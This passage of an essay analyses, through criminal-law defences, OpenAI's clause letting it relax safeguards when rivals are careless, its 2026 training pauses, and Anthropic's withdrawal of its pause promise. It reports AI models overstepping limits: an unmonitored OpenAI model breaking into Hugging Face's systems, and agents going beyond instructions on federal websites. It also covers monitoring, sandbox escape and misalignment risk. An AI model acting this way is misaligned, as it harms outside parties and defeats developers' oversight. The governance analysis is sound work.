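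A company also cannot prove that it was careful simply by showing that its competitors took no more care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court considered two tugs that had lost their coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed weather reports that would have led them to shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution, and that courts must decide what care requires. Common practice is still evidence of what is reasonable, but it is not conclusive. So if the rival mill had cut its price to $18 by no longer testing its flour for contamination, section 2(b) would let the first mill match that price. But if the first mill also stopped testing and a customer fell ill as a result, section 2(b) would not protect it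 from the customer's claim.

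## OpenAI's clause on rivals' safeguards, and its 2026 pause

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models. It has a written rule that lets it lower its safeguards against disasters if a competitor takes less care than it does, much as section 2(b) lets a flour mill lower its price.

In the summer and autumn of 2026 OpenAI had serious safety problems. It responded by pausing some of its training, although nothing obliged its rivals to do the same.

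### Section 4.3

The rule is section 4.3 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy the company uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release or develop further. The policy covers "severe harm", defined as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical", meaning it could create an unprecedented kind of threat, needs them during development.

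Section 4.3 applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires for that ability, on three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
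- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Suppose a rival releases a model that will help anyone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's equivalent model refuses dangerous requests, and OpenAI monitors for users who get around the refusals. Under section 4.3, OpenAI might keep the refusals but cut back on the monitoring, as long as it said so and could show that it was still doing more than the rival.

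OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement accompanying the policy, mentions only systems that a rival "releases". The policy section also covers systems that a rival has developed but not released. Outsiders can test a released model, but they would usually have to take a competitor's word for how it guards an unreleased one, so it is hard to see how OpenAI could rigorously confirm anything in that case.

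### A justification with something missing

A company that meets the conditions in section 4.3 is claiming a justification, because it claims that lowering its safeguards was permissible, and any other developer in the same position could claim the same. The test is whether the world becomes more dangerous. An excuse based on competition would require OpenAI to show that it was under pressure, for example that it was losing customers or would have gone out of business, and none of the conditions requires this. The duty to acknowledge the change publicly fits a justification too, since Gardner expects even justified wrongdoers to explain themselves.

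A company that follows section 4.3 can truthfully deny breaking its promises, because the exception is part of the policy. But the people a disaster would kill never agreed to the policy, so the company still has to justify exposing them to more risk.

The clause is incomplete as a lesser-evils defence. Section 3.02 of the *Model Penal Code* requires the defendant to have acted to prevent a greater harm. Section 4.3 requires only that OpenAI should not add much harm, and does not mention any harm that weaker safeguards would prevent. OpenAI reasons that a rival's carelessness can raise the risk so far that OpenAI's own safeguards achieve less. That makes the safeguards less valuable, but it is not a reason to remove them. OpenAI would also need to point to some benefit, such as a vaccine that researchers could develop sooner if the model refused fewer of their questions. If OpenAI's actual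 reason for lowering its safeguards was to win customers back, Fletcher and Gardner would say that it had no justification, however small the extra risk.

OpenAI also decides for itself whether an increase in risk is "meaningful" under section 4.3, whereas section 3.02 does not let a defendant decide which harm was greater. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide and a committee of the board oversees them. The information OpenAI promises to share would help outsiders check whether it was more protective than its rival, but not whether the overall risk had gone up.

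### Five small increases

The framework does not specify how large an increase in risk has to be to be meaningful. Suppose a rival's release puts the risk of severe harm somewhere in the world at 2% a year, and OpenAI would then add 0.15 percentage points by weakening its own safeguards. That addition is OpenAI's marginal risk, meaning the risk beyond what other developers' systems already impose. It amounts to about one extra disaster every 670 years, which OpenAI could plausibly call insignificant.

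If four other developers had the same clause and applied it one after another, each would take the risk it found as its baseline and add 0.15 points.

| Developer | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after | Increase on the risk before |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.00% | 2.15% | 7.5% |
| Second | 2.15% | 2.30% | 7.0% |
| Third | 2.30% | 2.45% | 6.5% |
| Fourth | 2.45% | 2.60% | 6.1% |
| Fifth | 2.60% | 2.75% | 5.8% |

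Together they have raised the yearly risk by 0.75 points, or more than a third. The chance of at least one such disaster in ten years rises from about 18% to about 24%. If a disaster killed or gravely injured 5,000 people, the expected toll would rise from 100 people a year to almost 138. Yet every developer could say it had hardly made a difference. The last could say so most easily because the others had already raised the baseline, so the test becomes easier to pass as the risk rises.

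The banana companies in Colombia raised the same problem, since each company's payments may have looked small beside the AUC's total income. One solution is for each developer to ask what would happen if every developer in its position did the same. OpenAI would then have to decide whether 0.75 points was meaningful, rather than 0.15. The phrase "overall risk" allows this reading but does not require it.

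Whether the risks add up like this depends on the danger. The framework distinguishes between malicious users, who get a model to help them do harm, and misaligned models, which do harm on their own. A terrorist needs only one model that will help. If the rival's model already answers every question, a second one may add very little risk. For misuse, then, the fifth developer might add much less than 0.15 points, and this is the best argument for section 4.3.

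The argument does not work for misaligned models, because a rival's failure to contain its model does not make OpenAI's model less likely to escape. Each badly guarded model is a separate danger, like the untested lines at two neighbouring chemical plants. Section 4.3 covers both dangers without distinguishing between them.

### Staying more protective than the rival

The obvious criticism of this clause is that it could start a race to the bottom, in which each company lowers its safeguards because the others have. Anticipating this, OpenAI explained in the framework that the third condition is meant to avoid such a race, and promised in the announcement to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

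Hypothetical safeguard scores from 0 to 100 show how far this answers the criticism. If OpenAI scores 80 and the careless rival scores 20, the third condition stops OpenAI from going down to 20, or to 15 in the hope of attracting customers who dislike safeguards. Here it is stricter than section 2(b), which lets a seller match its competitor's price exactly. If all five developers obey the condition, none of them will end up below the rival that prompted the reductions.

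But the third condition would allow OpenAI to drop from 80 to 21, and the other four could do the same. The whole industry would be almost as careless as its worst member. The first condition ought to prevent such a large drop, but it might not prevent a series of small ones. The rival may also have no clause of its own, and if it dropped to 10, the rest could drop to 11.

The condition can also require OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards again. If the rival improved to 60, OpenAI would have to go back above 60 to stay ahead. However, section 4.3 does not say what OpenAI must do if the rival withdraws its model. A seller that relies on section 2(b) may keep its lower price only while the competition lasts, but the framework has no equivalent rule.

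Better safeguards do not necessarily mean less risk, either. If OpenAI's model is more capable than the rival's, or has ten times as many users, it could do more damage despite its better safeguards. The ruling against the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* shows that taking as much care as everyone else in an industry may not be enough, so taking slightly more care than the most careless company may not be enough.

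### Has OpenAI ever used the clause?

OpenAI does not appear to have invoked section 4.3 by early December 2026. Doing so would have required a public acknowledgement, which would probably have attracted attention. OpenAI's statements about its safeguards that summer also described making them stricter.

Still, a rival's conduct could have influenced OpenAI's decisions without anyone invoking section 4.3. Under section 4.2, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient. It considers, among other things, "the baseline risk from other deployments", including competitors' models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. Section 4.2 does not require OpenAI to confirm anything rigorously, stay ahead of the competitor or announce that the competitor's carelessness made a difference. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases,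 but it may summarize or redact them. The stricter conditions in section 4.3 therefore protect less than they seem to, because OpenAI can make much the same argument under section 4.2 without meeting them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, news emerged that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup, while OpenAI was testing the model. OpenAI had not been monitoring it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

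Pachocki's explanation is an excuse based on ignorance, and it doesn't depend on what rivals did. On Gardner's view, the excuse works only if a competent AI developer could have made the same mistake. That is difficult to argue, because OpenAI had foreseen this kind of danger in writing more than a year earlier. In its 2025 framework, it warned that models good at hacking might get round the sandboxes and monitoring meant to contain them, and it treated test results as a lower limit on what a model could do. In its defence, OpenAI had been monitoring the work it considered riskiest, and nobody can watch everything equally closely, but an unreleased model that could run code was an obvious thing to watch.

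According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company immediately stopped research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restarted each project only once it was secure enough. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the statement appeared.

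Meanwhile, OpenAI was worried about Astra, a model that had not been involved in the break-in. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did meet that level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August OpenAI let some work on Astra continue under its strictest security rules and paused the rest. Continuing that work complied with the framework only if those rules counted as the missing Critical standard. OpenAI had also written in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. As of 18 August, it had promised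 the update but not made it.

### What monitoring costs

OpenAI's new monitoring system inspects a model's internal activity at every step as the model produces text. It passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which can alert staff. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. If running a model during training takes 1,000 hours of computing, monitoring it takes about 200 more. A rival that does not monitor its models could use those 200 hours to run them. Such a disadvantage tempts companies to drop a precaution when their competitors do. It is large enough to matter in a close race, but it hardly threatens a leading company's survival.

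### A second pause

In late September OpenAI paused the training of its latest models again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that over the summer OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident it had more safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again.

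A few days later OpenAI delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The model persisted longer with its tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorized behaviour. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). On 23 October the company said training had resumed under tighter security and without internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The second pause had lasted about four weeks.

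### Can one company slow down alone?

People often say that no AI company can slow down alone because its rivals would overtake it. This claim may be an excuse, meaning that nobody could reasonably expect a company to accept such a loss, or a justification, meaning that slowing down would do no good because somebody else would build the same models anyway.

The pauses are good evidence against the excuse, at least for short pauses by a leading company. OpenAI stopped important training twice in three months without waiting for a law or for its rivals to agree. The US government was not pressing for a general slowdown either. Around the time of the second pause, President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

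The first pause did not ruin OpenAI's business either. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that customers were using the new model so heavily that the company stopped accepting new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT plan. Silver and Garofalo would excuse a company only if it had to do wrong to protect its vital interests, and a company turning customers away a few weeks after a pause is not in that position.

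Pachocki (2026) wrote in the essay *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". Because the company said this and then acted on it, it would find it hard to claim later that it could not stop.

A company might survive four weeks without its most advanced training but not a year. OpenAI paused only some of its work, and a smaller developer struggling to raise money might not be able to afford even that. Like Chiquita, OpenAI knew much more about its own finances than outsiders did, so a developer that claims it cannot afford to pause should have to show its figures.

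OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. A company whose models break into other people's systems can expect lawsuits and worried customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that focusing more on safety would have downsides, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). The pauses therefore show that a company can stop when stopping is partly in its own interest, but not that it would stop purely to protect strangers.

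They provide even less evidence about the justification. To find out whether a pause made the world safer, we would need to know what OpenAI's rivals did in the meantime and whether OpenAI later made up the lost time. The pause may not have delayed the arrival of equally capable models. But this objection, like the argument for section 4.3, applies better to misuse than to models that escape. OpenAI's own models were less likely to break into another company while it was fixing their sandboxes, whatever its competitors were doing.

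Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI. Unlike section 4.3, this argument identifies a harm that the training might prevent. He warns that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness", though in criminal law terms it would be a justification. The argument also supports building models quickly more than it supports guarding them less. A poorly guarded model that acted against its owners would be a bad defence, and Pachocki himself says the defensive models need to be aligned, meaning that they reliably try to do what people intend.

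### The November proposal

OpenAI did not want to pause alone in the long run. At a staff meeting in September, Altman had raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with rival companies. On 30 November, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed that AI companies agree on common safety standards.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, describes OpenAI's two principles. The first is that AI should be limited in how much smarter than people it may become, although companies could relax the limits as safety techniques improved. The second is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before passing each new threshold of ability. For the first threshold, the main test would be whether developers can still reliably monitor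 what their models are doing.

OpenAI suggested measuring models' ability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture some of what a model gains by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code.

Altman and Brockman argued that shared standards would stop careful companies from losing out to faster ones. Such standards are the right remedy for the problem of the five developers, because a common limit applies to the developers' combined risk, whereas under section 4.3 each would consider only its own contribution. Arguing for shared standards also partly meets Heath's condition that companies lobby for common rules before pleading competitive pressure.

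OpenAI's proposal has no figure for the first limit, no timetable and no means of enforcement, and according to Faisal it does not mention governments. In his September essay, Pachocki had suggested that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce such standards, which would put much more pressure on a reluctant rival. A purely private agreement might also need careful drafting under American antitrust law, because the Supreme Court ruled against the engineers who agreed not to compete on price in the name of safety. At least one competitor was also prepared to slow down, since Anthropic said on the day of OpenAI's proposal that it was delaying the training of its next models by at least six weeks.

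### The missing rewrite

In August, OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework to reflect its new safeguards and more capable models. As of early December, it appears not to have published a revision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a legal compliance document from May, before the promise, says the Preparedness Framework will stay in use. In November, OpenAI described its current precautions in *Managing frontier AI risk*, but it does not seem to have presented this as the promised revision.

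Section 4.3 therefore probably still applies. OpenAI could improve it by limiting it to misuse, where a rival's carelessness can make OpenAI's safeguards less useful. OpenAI could also promise to count the risk from every developer that relies on the same argument, and to restore its safeguards once the rival has fixed or withdrawn its model.

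## Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised in 2023 to stop training more powerful AI whenever its safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise, partly because competitors might carry on regardless. This removed a constraint immediately, before any competitor had done what Anthropic feared, whereas OpenAI may never use section 4.3.

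### The promise and its exceptions

Anthropic made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for preventing catastrophes. Version 1.0, from September 2023, was concerned with disasters that kill thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic had to delay the model if those safeguards weren't ready.

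Suppose a model in training shows dangerous biological knowledge in March, but the filters that would stop it from helping terrorists won't be ready until June. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to pause for three months, even if its competitors did not.

The promise had one exception concerning competitors. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions, but only in consultation with governments, and it would make its case publicly as far as possible.

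The promise had become weaker by version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025. When Anthropic could not introduce the required safeguards immediately, it could rely on interim measures that reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A footnote also widened the exception for competitors. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangered the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because it would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The footnote resembles OpenAI's section 4.3, except that Anthropic did not promise to stay more careful than the rival.

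### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4, which appears to be the latest and has been in force since 8 July 2026, keeps this division.

Anthropic's recommendations for developers differ most from its own plans when the models are most powerful. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that a developer whose models can automate AI research make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for such models includes ambitious security research, thorough records of AI development and outside review, but no guarantee of safety. For models that could help amateurs make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendation. It therefore gave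 up its promise mainly for the most powerful models, where the promise would have been hardest to keep.

Anthropic replaced the promise with two kinds of publication. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one of these goals in October 2026, three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its biological-weapons filters. Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks.

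In April, after readers found the new policy unclear, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause its work whenever it saw fit. Any company can do that, so the addition gave outsiders nothing to rely on.

### "Less safe", "cannot" and "blazing ahead"

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". The least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. This is a lesser-evils claim, and it is more complete than OpenAI's (section 4.3) because it identifies a harm that continuing development would prevent.

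Anthropic also wrote that it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. That sounds as if it is unable to do so, and a single company can't implement some of the safeguards alone. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

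However, the 2023 policy obliged Anthropic to stop if it had not met the safety requirements, even if meeting them was impossible. Similarly, a driver who can't repair his brakes can still leave the car at home. John Park could have escaped conviction by showing that he was powerless to keep rodents out of the warehouse, but Anthropic was not powerless to stop training a model. "Cannot" must therefore mean either that pausing would require a greater sacrifice than anyone could reasonably expect of the company, which is an excuse, or that pausing would do no good, which is the lesser-evils claim again.

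Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". He was offering a justification if he meant that a pause would only let a more dangerous developer take the lead, and any careful developer in the same position could use that defence. But he may have meant that no company could be expected to let its rivals get far ahead, which is an excuse. An excuse would concede that continuing without adequate safeguards is wrong, and Anthropic would have to show that falling behind threatened something more vital than its market share.

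Some of Anthropic's other reasons had little to do with rivals. It had found its danger thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. These difficulties are a good reason to redraw the thresholds, but they do not explain why Anthropic should be free to continue after a model has clearly crossed one.

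Anthropic could also deny wrongdoing. It had always described the policy as a living document and it announced the change openly, so it broke no rule about how to change the policy. But a promise to pause is worth little if the company can withdraw it as soon as pausing looks expensive. Gardner holds that a promise excludes some reasons for breaking it. If so, this one should exclude the most predictable reason, that competitors would get ahead. The earlier versions of the policy did let competitors' conduct count, but only when it created a serious danger.

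### Would a pause make the world less safe?

Anthropic's lesser-evils argument depends on four claims:

1. If Anthropic paused, its rivals would continue without strong safeguards.
2. Anthropic would then lose influence over how AI develops.
3. That influence reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than Anthropic's own models increase it.
4. No milder course would protect the influence as well.

There is reasonable evidence that some rivals would continue if others paused. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's argument that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever carried on while others paused "could inherit the lead". No company can be sure what its competitors are doing, and some of those competitors are in China.

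Rivals sometimes follow a good example. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own in 2023. OpenAI also paused without waiting for its rivals, although only after Anthropic had changed its policy. On Greenawalt's view, Anthropic needed only good evidence in February that its rivals would carry on, whereas Fletcher and Gardner would ask whether the rivals would in fact have done so.

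It also matters how careful those rivals are. If a company as careful as Anthropic took the lead, the pause would hurt Anthropic's shareholders but not obviously anyone else.

The claim about lost influence is much stronger for long pauses than for short ones. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival were three months behind, a six-week pause would halve Anthropic's lead, and a six-month pause would leave Anthropic three months behind.

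A company that is not in the lead can still have influence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's good practices. He thinks this works best for the leader but concedes in a footnote that it also works to some extent for others. When people choose Anthropic over another employer because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the employer they turned down, and he finds that other companies then become much more interested in the practice. His example suggests that a pause might even help a company's influence, because keeping an expensive promise to pause would be an excellent practice to be known for.

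Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after it announced the delay, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. That is little evidence of how investors would react to a year-long pause. A developer that stopped for that long might well lose the money, staff and advanced models it needs for safety research.

The claim that Anthropic's influence reduces risk is the hardest to test. The company's best evidence is that rivals copied its policy and its filters against biological weapons, and that the ideas behind such policies helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. But in February it admitted that its thresholds had not produced the agreement about AI risks it had hoped for, and that governments had acted slowly. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the benefits of its position as a leading developer, but nobody has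 measured how much that position reduces risk.

The benefit would have to be large. Suppose other developers' models create a 2% risk of catastrophe each year, and Anthropic's models add 0.4 percentage points. To make up for that, Anthropic's influence would have to reduce the others' risk by a fifth, to 1.6%. If competing with Anthropic also makes the others hurry, raising their risk to 2.3%, Anthropic would have to reduce that risk by about 30% to leave the world as safe as it would have been without Anthropic, and a lesser-evils defence would require a larger reduction still.

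Amodei accepts a tension here, because being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026) makes this the centre of his criticism in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safeguards, and that the safeguards it is racing towards are still "woefully inadequate". If he is right about the safeguards, others copying them will not make up for the extra speed.

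The biggest difficulty for Anthropic is that it had milder options than withdrawing the promise. Version 2.2 already let it lower its safeguards if a rival seriously endangered the world, but otherwise kept the promise. Anthropic could also have limited the length of any pause, or stopped building more capable models while continuing safety research on the ones it had.

Anthropic answers that the old policy would have failed even without a reckless rival, because one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the most powerful models. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it rightly declined because it thought this would betray the policy's purpose. This problem is a reason to make a better promise, such as a pause of up to six months while an outside body decides which safeguards are feasible, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had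 to give up promising to pause.

### A danger that had not yet arisen

Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for. The sentence remains in the July version. A danger that is merely likely would not meet the Supreme Court of Canada's standard, and even under section 3.02 Anthropic would have to believe that its action was necessary.

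In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Doing so was not itself training a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. If Anthropic ever did that, it would need a separate justification, and by then the facts about its rivals might be clearer.

There is a case for withdrawing a promise early. If Anthropic had kept the promise until a rival behaved recklessly and then abandoned it within a week, everyone relying on it would have had less time to adjust. Legislators also have a better reason to act if they know that no company will stop voluntarily.

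The disadvantage is that competitors immediately lost the reassurance of knowing that Anthropic would stop at a known threshold, including any developer considering its own pause in March 2026. Dan-Cohen's worry about excuses applies here too, because companies act differently when they hear in advance that another company will probably not pause. Each may then treat the others' likely refusal as a reason to refuse as well. Anthropic may therefore have made a race without safeguards slightly more likely by preparing for one.

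### Did Anthropic help create the race?

A company that pleads the pressure of a race should expect questions about its own part in that race, because prior fault can weaken either defence. The Farben tribunal, for example, refused to let executives plead orders they had helped bring about. Anthropic trains some of the most capable models in the world, and each release gives its competitors more reason to hurry. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, and that some of them think it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

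Prior fault does not require sole responsibility, so Anthropic could be at fault for its part in the race even if OpenAI and Google, which were developing powerful models before Anthropic existed, would have raced without it. Similarly, a court could hold Hermann Röchling to account for urging the German government to extend its forced-labour programme to young Belgians, even though he did not invent the programme.

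Anthropic's better reply is that helping to set the pace was not a fault. Amodei says he knew the risks and founded the company to reduce them, for its competitors' models as well as its own. Someone who joins a dangerous convoy to slow it down is not reckless just because she foresaw the danger. This reply works only if Anthropic's influence does reduce risk, or if Anthropic at least had good reason to expect that it would. The claim that its influence reduces risk is also the part of the lesser-evils argument with the least evidence.

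Prior fault also weakens an excuse more than a justification. The mother who carelessly started the fire should still rescue her son. Even if Anthropic was wrong to speed up the race, stopping now might make things worse, and it should not do that as a penance. But if Anthropic says it could not bear to fall behind, that excuse is weaker because it chose to compete in a race whose pressures it understood, and had already provided for reckless competitors in its 2023 policy. A defendant who had knowingly taken such a risk would have a weak claim under Section 2.09.

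Even with a good justification, a company that had helped create the danger would have a larger moral remainder than one that had not. Anthropic would owe the public more than an explanation, and it should work harder than others for rules that would end the race. It has done some of this. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic supported a pause if several leading developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions. In November Amodei proposed laws that would limit how fast AI could be used to improve itself. But a draft bill of Anthropic's that leaked in the autumn would have overridden much state regulation, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted that it was clearly better than no bill. Amodei has since said that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

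### The promises that remain

Appendix A of the policy contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The two that could require a delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that appear to have helped double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
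| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay until it can |
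| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Suppose four companies have highly capable models. Three of them, including Anthropic, are about equally careful, and the fourth is reckless. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and its competitors are not all careful. Yet this is the situation Anthropic says it is worried about, and perhaps the most likely one in a close race.

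The same gap appears when Anthropic doesn't know how careful its competitors are. OpenAI must confirm that a rival has been careless before it can relax its safeguards under section 4.3. Anthropic needs strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have been careful before their conduct obliges it to delay. Because AI companies keep so much secret, OpenAI's rule will usually leave its safeguards in place, while Anthropic's will usually leave it free to continue.

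Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, and its November delay suggests it meant this. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect its next model from theft and to improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. The company was moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety work.

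Anthropic has also promised to give reasons if it relies on marginal risk. If it decides that the risk from the whole industry is high, and continues partly because its own models add little to it, its Risk Report must cover four further subjects:

- how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models or developing better ones
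- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. The Trust is an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

These requirements are better than OpenAI's in that Anthropic has to say what the benefit is. The duty to report its efforts to get regulation also resembles Heath's condition for pleading competitive pressure. Anthropic also promises to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it thinks it has added little to the total risk. But Anthropic itself decides whether marginal risk has played a "major" part. The policy also sets no limit on how much risk several developers could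 add together if each relied on the same argument, a problem it shares with section 4.3.

### Was it better to withdraw the promise than to keep it?

Anthropic's critics argue that a promise to pause is most valuable when the company would rather not keep it. Amodei says he would stop if he came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he also thinks stopping or pausing AI development is "infeasible and undesirable". Critics reasonably ask what evidence would change his mind, now that crossing a threshold no longer commits Anthropic to pausing. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that even Anthropic's call in June for a coordinated slowdown was genuine, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. In November a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that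 Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

The change is easier to defend as an act of honesty. If Anthropic had concluded that it would not stop training while a reckless rival continued, leaving the promise in place would have misled legislators, customers and its own staff. The new policy also requires Anthropic to disclose more. Under the old one, it could announce that it had met its own safety level, whereas now it must describe the remaining risk and explain why it thinks the benefits outweigh it.

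The November delay supports both sides. It shows that Anthropic can pause for safety without having promised to and without its competitors agreeing first. But it also undermines the claim that Anthropic could not make any unilateral commitment, since the company committed to a six-week delay and said it would extend it if necessary. Anthropic has also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier-advancing model to improve later ones. Amodei suggests a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models.

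Anthropic was right to withdraw a promise it did not intend to keep, but it has not shown that it needed to replace that promise with so little. A commitment to pause for a few months at a clear threshold would have withstood most of Anthropic's objections.

### What METR could check

If Anthropic ever relies on a lesser-evils defence, outsiders will need a way to test it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has already tested a simpler claim. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. This claim is close to a denial of wrongdoing, because a company that imposes very little risk has little to justify.

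Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such damage, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. As models become more capable, METR's main reason for agreeing will disappear, and Anthropic will have to rely more on the safeguards, which impressed METR less.

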